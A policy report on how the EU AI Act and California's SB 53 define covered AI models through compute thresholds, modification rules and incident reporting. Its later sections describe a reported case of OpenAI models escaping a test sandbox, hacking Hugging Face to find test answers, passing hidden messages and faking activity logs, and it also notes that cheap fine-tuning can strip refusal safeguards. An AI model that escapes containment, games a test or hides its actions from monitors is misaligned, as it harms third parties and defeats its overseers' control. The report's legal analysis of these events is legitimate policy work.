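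Federal policy has therefore moved the check from the model to the laboratory. This helps because a design cannot infect anyone until it is physically made, and a supplier can screen an order regardless of which model produced the design. But the policy binds only those who receive federal funding for the life sciences, and the government's standards institute has warned that current screening tools could fail to detect new sequences designed by AI. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that two senators introduced a biosecurity bill in February 2026, but Congress has not passed a broad law on AI and biology. State laws do not cover every biological model either. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the largest version of ESM3 used about a hundredth of that.

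### When a changed model becomes a new one

Developers usually change a model after training it, by compressing it, merging it with other models or training it further. Other companies do the same to models they download. A law that gives duties to a model's provider therefore has to specify when a change creates a new model with a new provider.

The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and that anything the original provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. Throughout that life, the provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the dangers. Because the original provider already has these duties, it doesn't need a rule about when they begin.

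A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The new provider has to document only the modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the safety duties for the modified model.

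A company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25, the level at which the act presumes such risk) and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. These fallback figures are usually stricter, because most covered models used more compute than the threshold. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model above would become a provider only if it did not know and could not estimate the original compute.

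The Commission made the test relative because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. By the formula, further training of the whole model exceeds the threshold when the new data are more than a third of the original data. If the model in the example has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 4.2 trillion new tokens.

A modification can change a model's behaviour greatly with far less. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes

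6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP,

which is about 400,000 times less than the limit. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, this is about 17 hours of work for one chip, compared with nearly 7 million hours for 10^25 operations. Paul Scharre, in a commentary for CNAS (2023), a US research organisation, wrote that training costing a few hundred dollars can often modify a finished model, and that it can easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous tasks.

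The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the limit now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It argues that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effect of smaller ones. That is reasonable if customers fine-tune the model on the provider's servers, where the provider can refuse. A provider that has published the parameters can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards but cannot stop them.

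Lowering the limit far enough to catch such changes would also cover a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about its return policy. Both modifications could use the same amount of compute, so testing whether the model still refuses to help with weapons would distinguish them much better.

### An agent made of several models

Many products now combine several models with other software. An agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, might use one model to plan and another to write code, along with a web browser, stored notes, and a program that passes messages between these parts.

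Sun and colleagues found that some existing definitions treat a model as the product of training, while others treat it as a representation of something in the world. The second kind suits a weather model, but it is hard to say what a chatbot's model represents, especially after fine-tuning. They therefore base their own definition on what training produces. Under their framework, the agent is fairly clearly one system, whose components are two models, the browser, the notes and the program.

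When an agent relies on two models, each model keeps its own provider and its own training compute. If each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, neither would reach the EU's presumption of systemic risk, even though the agent relies on a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The European Commission tells providers to add up the compute when they merge the parameters of two models into one, but an agent leaves the models separate. The one-third rule would not cover a company that gives its agent access to a bank account, because this uses no training compute, even though it could change what the agent can do more than months of training. The act's rules for AI systems would still apply, but their heavier duties depend on the agent's intended use.

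Companies can also use the boundary between model and system in their defence. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its facial database. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, a difference Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to privacy law. Under their definitions, the algorithm would be a model and the database another part of the system, so a regulator with power over systems could deal with both together.

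### Twenty jurisdictions

Most other governments have not tried to measure breadth. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and other places that have no developer of the most advanced models. It distinguishes five ways these documents bring a model into scope.

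| Way into scope | What decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Whether the model fits a written description | Article 3(63) |
| Capability | Whether it crosses a number, such as training compute | The EU's presumption at 10^25 |
| Use context | How or where someone deploys it | One of South Korea's tests |
| Designation | Whether a public authority has named it | The Commission's power to designate models |
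| Output | What kind of content it produces | Most definitions of "generative AI" |

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a similar category. The exceptions are Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Fifteen of the seventeen rely only on a written description, the type of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical threshold and a power to designate models. Without a threshold, developers in the other fifteen have to decide whether a description fits their model.

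More than two-thirds of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues found do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen define generative AI only by what it produces. Such a definition covers a program that can only draw logos, but it would leave out ESM3 unless protein sequences count as content. Half of the 52 describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Many of the others mix the two or refer just to "AI" or "technology".

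Definitions are also rarer in binding law than in guidance. Of the 101 documents in the study, 42 contain a definition, but only 5 of the 20 binding ones do. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise where precision matters least. This is a fair criticism of some laws, but many binding rules don't need a definition. For example, a Brazilian resolution on synthetic campaign material applies to whoever distributes the material, so it doesn't matter whether the model that made it was general-purpose.

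A government that wants to regulate model developers needs a definition, because it has to tell them which models the rules cover. Few governments have tried so far, and as of 30 July 2026, the EU was the only one of the twenty that legally required developers to evaluate their models.

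## Training compute as the dividing line

The EU's test of breadth covers ordinary chatbots as well as the most capable models, so the AI Act uses a second test, training compute, to pick out the models that may be dangerous. California, New York and Illinois also use training compute, with a threshold ten times as high as the EU's.

### What each threshold counts

Chapter 5 of the EU AI Act (Articles 51–56) contains the presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose general-purpose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. New York Senate bill S. 8828, which replaced the state's original definitions, uses California's wording to define a frontier model.

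| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Operations counted | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Stages counted | Everything intended to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
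| Small model trained from a larger one | Includes the larger model's compute | No specific rule |

These lists can give different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 10^25 to generate synthetic training data with another model, and 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 under the EU's list but probably 9.5 × 10^25 under California's, because SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. In that case, the model would fall just below California's threshold for a frontier model.

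Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only the 8 × 10^25 operations used in pre-training. Their paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, is a detailed defence of the measure from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They argued that research on how performance grows with compute is about pre-training, and that recalculating the total each time a model is fine-tuned would be impractical. Fine-tuning also usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of.

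That was a reasonable choice in 2024. But developers have since focused more on reinforcement learning, and a threshold that ignored it would miss part of what makes current models capable. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have taken a middle course by treating a covered model as a new one once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

The two thresholds originally applied to different groups of models. In July 2024, by Heim and Koessler's count, one model available in the EU had officially crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4. No developer had reported a model above 10^26, the American threshold, which first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The EU's threshold therefore covered the most capable models of the time, while the American one covered no known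 model. An early version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the compute threshold, but legislators amended it to exclude them, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls predictably as the compute used to train it increases. Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue goals their developers did not intend. They also tend to have more users, so their failures harm more people.

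Compute and loss are closely related, but the links from loss to capabilities and from capabilities to harm are less reliable. Capabilities sometimes appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, where smaller versions scored close to zero and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a time. Harm also depends on how many people want to carry out attacks and how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be measured from the model.

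In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy", but they think Hooker misunderstood what a threshold is for. In their view, companies and regulators should use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine. Tests of what a model can do should then determine which safety measures it needs.

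SB 53 roughly follows this plan. Compute determines which models are covered, and each large developer must then describe the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's approach is similar, but it also requires providers above the threshold to reduce systemic risks. Heim and Koessler wanted the detailed rules to vary these risk-reduction measures according to test results.

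Their reply to Hooker is more convincing for harmless models above the threshold, which tests can clear, than for dangerous models below it, which nobody has to test. A crude filter can therefore work if it is set low enough. That makes Hooker's warning about obsolescence more serious than the filter's crudeness, because a threshold that was low enough in 2024 may not be now.

### Knowing the number in advance

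A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that companies do this anyway, because a large run needs tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A law can therefore require a developer to protect a model from theft while it is still in training. Capability tests cannot trigger such a duty, because they can only be run on a trained model.

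Later training makes the calculation less certain. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, then adds another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Under SB 53 the improved version is a frontier model, although the company may not have planned this when it began. The company will still know the model's status before releasing the new version, so a compute threshold mostly keeps its advantage over capability tests.

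### Measuring and checking it

Compute is also a single number that a developer can easily work out from the model's design or from its records of chip use. An outsider can check it without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would need at least five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and a year to reach 10^26. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it could judge whether the customer's claim was plausible.

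Few outsiders know how much compute was used to train a model. The largest developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and a company that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to confirm its figures. The transparency report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include its training compute. There is also no agreed standard for calculating training compute. Most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, not test runs or later training.

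Outside estimates therefore vary a lot. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that "no current foundation models meet this threshold" and that 10^26 is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The stated distance cannot be right, since several models had probably passed 10^25, one order of magnitude below the threshold, by mid-2024. Other commentators put today's leading models at about 10^27. Heim and Koessler are right that compute is easy to measure for the company doing the training, but a regulator would need the power to see the company's records.

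### Who can afford to cross the threshold

Training compute costs money, so a high threshold leaves out most universities, start-ups and individual researchers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, assuming that a developer could rent an advanced chip for $1.80 an hour, a price they called optimistic. At the chip speed in this report's earlier examples, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the same runs would cost $125 million and $12.5 million at that rent. None of these figures includes staff or experiments.

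This protection weakens as chips improve. For the chips used in machine learning, the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026. The threshold would then cover smaller companies even if legislators did not change it.

New York's original law dealt with this by adding a cost condition. According to Cooley, a model had to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition was already stricter, and it would have excluded more models each year as chips became cheaper. The amended law drops the cost condition and uses revenue to limit which developers have the heavier duties.

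### More efficient training

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time, because researchers find better training methods, model designs and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale to compare models that never took the same tests. It estimates that the compute needed to reach the same score falls to about a sixth each year.

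At that rate, if a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the number needed after *t* years is

10^26 / 6^t.

If better methods cut the training compute a model needs sixfold each year, a requirement of 10^26 operations falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and below 10^25 after a little over 15 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an older, slower estimate, in which better methods for language models were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

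| Time from now | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | Operations needed, 2.5-fold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Falls below 10^25 after | 15 months | 30 months |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. At the faster rate, a developer could by mid-April 2027 use less than a tenth of the compute to match a model that only just met the threshold when the law took effect. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore restore the original coverage for only about 15 months.

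These figures describe what is possible with the best methods, which many developers lack because the leading companies keep them secret. Companies also tend to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to use less compute, which keeps their largest models above the threshold. The companies most likely to fall below it are those that are a year or two behind the leaders and have since learned the same techniques.

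Heim and Koessler discussed this problem in 2024 and expected any change in the relationship between compute and risk to be gradual. They distinguished it from evasion, since a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. The distinction matters for judging a company's motives, but a model that falls below the threshold because of better methods is unsupervised whether or not its developer intended that result.

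### Work moved to the time of use

Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one token takes.

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a training compute of 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. A 500-token answer from this model takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the work for one question rises a hundredfold, to about 10^16 operations, but its training compute doesn't change. Training compute also stays the same if a user runs a thousand copies on one problem and keeps the best answer.

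Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years it studied as in the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing alone cannot show how much each contributed. This matters legally because SB 53 counts the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute the model later uses to reason.

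Counting the compute used to run a system would not be a simple remedy, because a threshold on the total for all users would measure popularity more than danger. For a popular product, that total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, mostly because many people ask it ordinary questions.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire similar abilities on many tasks without repeating the larger model's training. Suppose the model above, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, learned partly from a trillion tokens generated by a model with 400 billion parameters and a training compute of 2 × 10^26 operations. Generating those tokens would have taken about 8 × 10^23 operations, or about 9% of the smaller model's training compute.

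Whether the smaller model is covered depends on where its developer is. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that EU providers must include the original model's compute when they distil a smaller one. The total would be more than 2 × 10^26, well above the EU's threshold. This rule works best when one company owns both models. A company that trained on answers from a competitor's chatbot would have to estimate the original model's compute, which the competitor keeps secret.

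New York's original law also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the example would have cost about $6.3 million, so the law would have covered it. The new definition has no such clause.

Under California's definition, a court would more naturally treat a distilled model as a new model with 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, because it usually has its own parameters and its own training run. The definition also counts the developer's "material modifications" to an earlier foundation model, and a lawyer could argue that distillation is one. When New York adopted California's wording, it removed a rule aimed at distillation, one of the cheapest ways to build a capable model with fewer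 than 10^26 operations.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

More efficient training makes dangerous models cheaper, but companies also keep training larger ones. Training compute for the largest models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the EU's threshold within months.

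Epoch AI made similar projections from trends in chip prices, the length of training runs and how companies divide compute among models. It concluded that any rule based on a compute threshold will cover many models unless the threshold rises over time. It also expects its counts to be too low once a threshold is far below the frontier, because fewer people document ordinary models.

The forecasts seem to support a higher threshold, while the efficiency estimates support a lower one. The right choice depends on what the legislature wants to cover. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the frontier moves up, a model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations is no longer close to it, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that do not fit the definition.

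California defines a catastrophic risk by deaths and damage. A model that can help someone kill fifty people is equally dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the two-hundredth best. On this view, the compute threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, unless society gets better at defending itself. But California's legislators also wanted the threshold to track the frontier and spare companies that are behind it, and a single number cannot meet all these aims for long.

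The forecasts may also be too high. Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute companies use, and if they overestimate it, they will expect too many models to cross each threshold. In December 2026 one of the leading developers said that outsiders had overestimated compute use.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Many had used considerably less. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post mainly about using pretraining loss to measure progress.

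Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, argued the same day that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. In this account, compute remains important, but regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

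Some of Anthropic's best models used less training compute than a simple extrapolation would have predicted. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Two years of fourfold annual growth would have moved that range to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27.

The disclosure is good evidence that a model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without being a frontier model under SB 53. Anthropic's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This strengthens the comparison, because the act also counts stages after pre-training. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under California law to publish a transparency report for most of its 2026 models.

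Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so it is harder to draw conclusions about any one of them. Because Anthropic said only "most", several models could be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same forum, guesses that the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, are above it and that several of its Opus models are below. His guess is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but it is based on estimates of prices and chip use.

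The total under SB 53 may also differ from Anthropic's. If the company built one model by continuing to train another, the law counts the original run as well, and it is unclear from the statement whether Anthropic did the same. The disclosure also does not exempt the company itself. A developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, so Anthropic could have to publish a safety framework for its largest model while its other models are not covered.

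The disclosure is almost no help in determining how EU rules classify a model. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 6 × 10^24 are both below 10^26, but only the first is presumed to have systemic risk. The disclosure also covers only one company. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges that the company cannot see their figures, so other companies' models of similar ability may well be above 10^26.

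Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient and in supporting its own policy proposals. But its disclosure gave competitors information they could use and weakens any claim that existing law already covers Anthropic's models.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety, citing dangers such as biological attacks and a loss of human control.

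Supporters of the lower threshold argue that capable models now fall below the higher one, and Anthropic's models are the best evidence. McCandlish added that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because efficient training has kept more of its models under 10^26. The company considers that reasonable. Limiting the rule to large developers is meant to spare small ones the cost, so the threshold can be low enough to cover efficient models without covering every start-up that trains one.

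David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on 30 November to the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, so rules written for the most advanced AI would also cover the developers of much weaker systems, including start-ups and independent developers. He also argued that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily, so the rules would protect them from competition.

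The point about costs is sound in principle, because much of the work of writing a safety plan or testing a model is the same whatever the company's size. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a company earning $20 million but 0.1% of the revenue of one earning $5 billion. Sacks had earlier argued that smaller, specialised models put pressure on the large closed developers because they are cheaper and faster. If he is right, a rule that drove those models out of the market would also hurt customers.

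Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the comparison with 10^27 by showing that some frontier models used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times as many as a 10^25 run. But it also supports Sacks's case, because if a company can build a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, more start-ups will soon be able to afford one. A 10^25 run already costs only several million dollars in chip rental.

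Limiting the law to large developers answers the objection at first, because a small start-up would have no duties however much compute it used. The objection therefore depends mainly on the law covering more companies later. A fixed revenue threshold covers more companies as they grow and as prices rise, and Congress could remove the threshold after an accident at a small company. Even at the start, the law would cover a start-up controlled by a large company if it counted affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does.

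Facts that the companies hold could settle much of this disagreement. The most useful would be a list of the developers with models between 10^25 and 10^26, with their revenues. The published forecasts give only the number of models, so they don't show whether a hundred models would come from ten large companies or eighty start-ups, which would be very different cases. Testing those models would show whether Sacks is right to call them less capable, and the first companies to comply with the state laws could report what compliance cost them.

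Present evidence favors Anthropic's view that a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high, at least for its own models, while Sacks has a good argument for covering only large developers. Neither side has stressed the drawback of exempting small ones. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a small developer in early 2028 could use fewer than 10^25 operations to match a model that now needs 10^26, and the proposed law would not apply because both the developer and the training run would be too small.

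## Which developers and which incidents must be reported: the Hugging Face case

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but a law that requires incident reports must also define an incident. California's SB 53 had been in effect for about six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the event.

### What happened

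OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Accounts differ on whether two or three models took part. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

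OpenAI later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The local news site Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, and that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators examined only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

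### Was OpenAI covered?

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

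Outsiders cannot confirm that training the models took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model. Inferring this from the models' abilities would be risky, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below that threshold.

OpenAI is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started training, at least one such model. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press, September 2025) listed OpenAI among five companies that the law would cover. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She could have meant the compute threshold or the severity of incidents, and Mission Local took her to mean severity.

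OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, which would make it a *large* frontier developer. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but large ones have other duties too, such as sending Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, normally every three months.

One of the models was unreleased, but that also makes no difference to the reporting duty. SB 53 does not limit the duty to released models, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use.

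The definitions may leave a gap for models still in training, though. A company becomes a frontier developer once it "intends to use" enough compute, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes when the run is 40% complete. The company is already a frontier developer, but the model's training has used only 8 × 10^25 operations, so the definition of a frontier model, read literally, does not yet cover it.

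### Was it a critical safety incident?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Decisive words | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, access to or changes to a frontier model's weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury, and the models attacked another company's systems |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm far below the required scale |
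| Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| Deception of the developer | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The definition of catastrophic risk requires both large-scale harm (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) and one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of the developer or user. The models' conduct at Hugging Face fits the last two well. The act counts intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to the damage, but nothing in the published accounts suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion.

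The deception clause is the closest fit. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Faking activity logs looks like an example.

Only the deception clause has an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and deceiving OpenAI's own monitors is a different behaviour. KQED therefore goes further than the text when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that a hacking test naturally encourages a model to hide what it did, but that would make the exception much wider than its wording suggests.

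The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is harder to apply. Agents that escape, coordinate, hide their actions and attack a real company do much of what worried the legislature. But breaking into a company to cheat on a test does not show that a model would contribute to 50 deaths. The act also does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase, which could be earlier models or what the developer believed about this model the day before.

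### Which condition failed

On 10 August two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. In the remark that Mission Local quotes, Snow did not say which condition the hack failed to meet, so anyone who knows SB 53 for its compute threshold could easily think he meant that the models were too small.

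The agency's later statement to Mission Local seems to rely on the definition of an incident rather than on how much compute a model had used. A spokesperson said that the reporting duty does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company.

The statute supports this reading. Even if every model involved had used more than 10^26 operations, the event would not meet three of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was too small. Compute would matter only if the event met the fourth definition, the deception clause, and no official has publicly said that it did. The most likely explanation is therefore that the event did not count as a critical safety incident, whatever the size of the models.

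When Snow spoke at the hearing, the fullest public evidence that the agents had deceived their developer was not yet available, so the deception clause could not get the close look it deserved. OpenAI staff had described the agents' message boards at a security conference a few days earlier, but METR did not publish its investigation until 26 August.

### How the definition became so narrow

According to San Francisco Public Press, the July 2025 version of SB 53 required companies to report theft or unauthorised modification of model weights that could lead to safety risks. An amendment on 5 September limited this to events that result in injury or death. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said it could not answer questions about who had made individual edits or why. Other amendments widened the law, for example by lowering the number of casualties in the definition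 of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away any safeguards it still has. Under the bill's final wording, a company whose most dangerous model had been stolen would not have to tell the state until somebody was injured.

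A press release on Wiener's California Senate page does not mention this limit. It gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies must report, so a reader would reasonably expect the requirement to cover the Hugging Face incident.

New York's original bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, covered events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for its sponsor said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The Hugging Face incident would probably have qualified if the bill covered the models involved. New York has since amended its law so that it largely follows California's.

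The California Legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The definition of a reportable incident is too narrow for that purpose, because three of its four parts apply only after someone has been harmed.

### The same facts under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that this incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

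The EU's test is easier to meet in two respects. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is much safer to assume that OpenAI's models exceeded it. The harm can also be smaller. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
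- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The break-in could count as serious harm to property, for which the act sets no minimum amount. It could also count as a breach of fundamental rights if the models took personal data, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the models had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

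A company that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has less to decide about what to report, because the code lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. The code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, asks for a first report within five days, a third of the time California allows. In July 2026, however, the Commission could not yet fine a provider for failing to report, because its power to do so began in August.

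### Models that stay inside the company

EU law is much less clear about models that a company has not released. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A pre-release model that escapes during a test seems to fit this exclusion. If so, it is not a general-purpose model under the act, and Article 55 does not apply to it.

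OpenAI described only one of the models as pre-release, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers. If it was on the EU market when the tests took place, the act applied to it, and the definition does not clearly exempt a released model while its provider tests it internally. On this reading, the incident was reportable because a released model took part, and a similar attack by the unreleased model alone might not have been reportable.

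The act arguably covers unreleased models too. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, and development comes before release. The Commission also treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an unreleased version comes from the same run as a released one, the provider would struggle to argue that it is a separate model outside the act.

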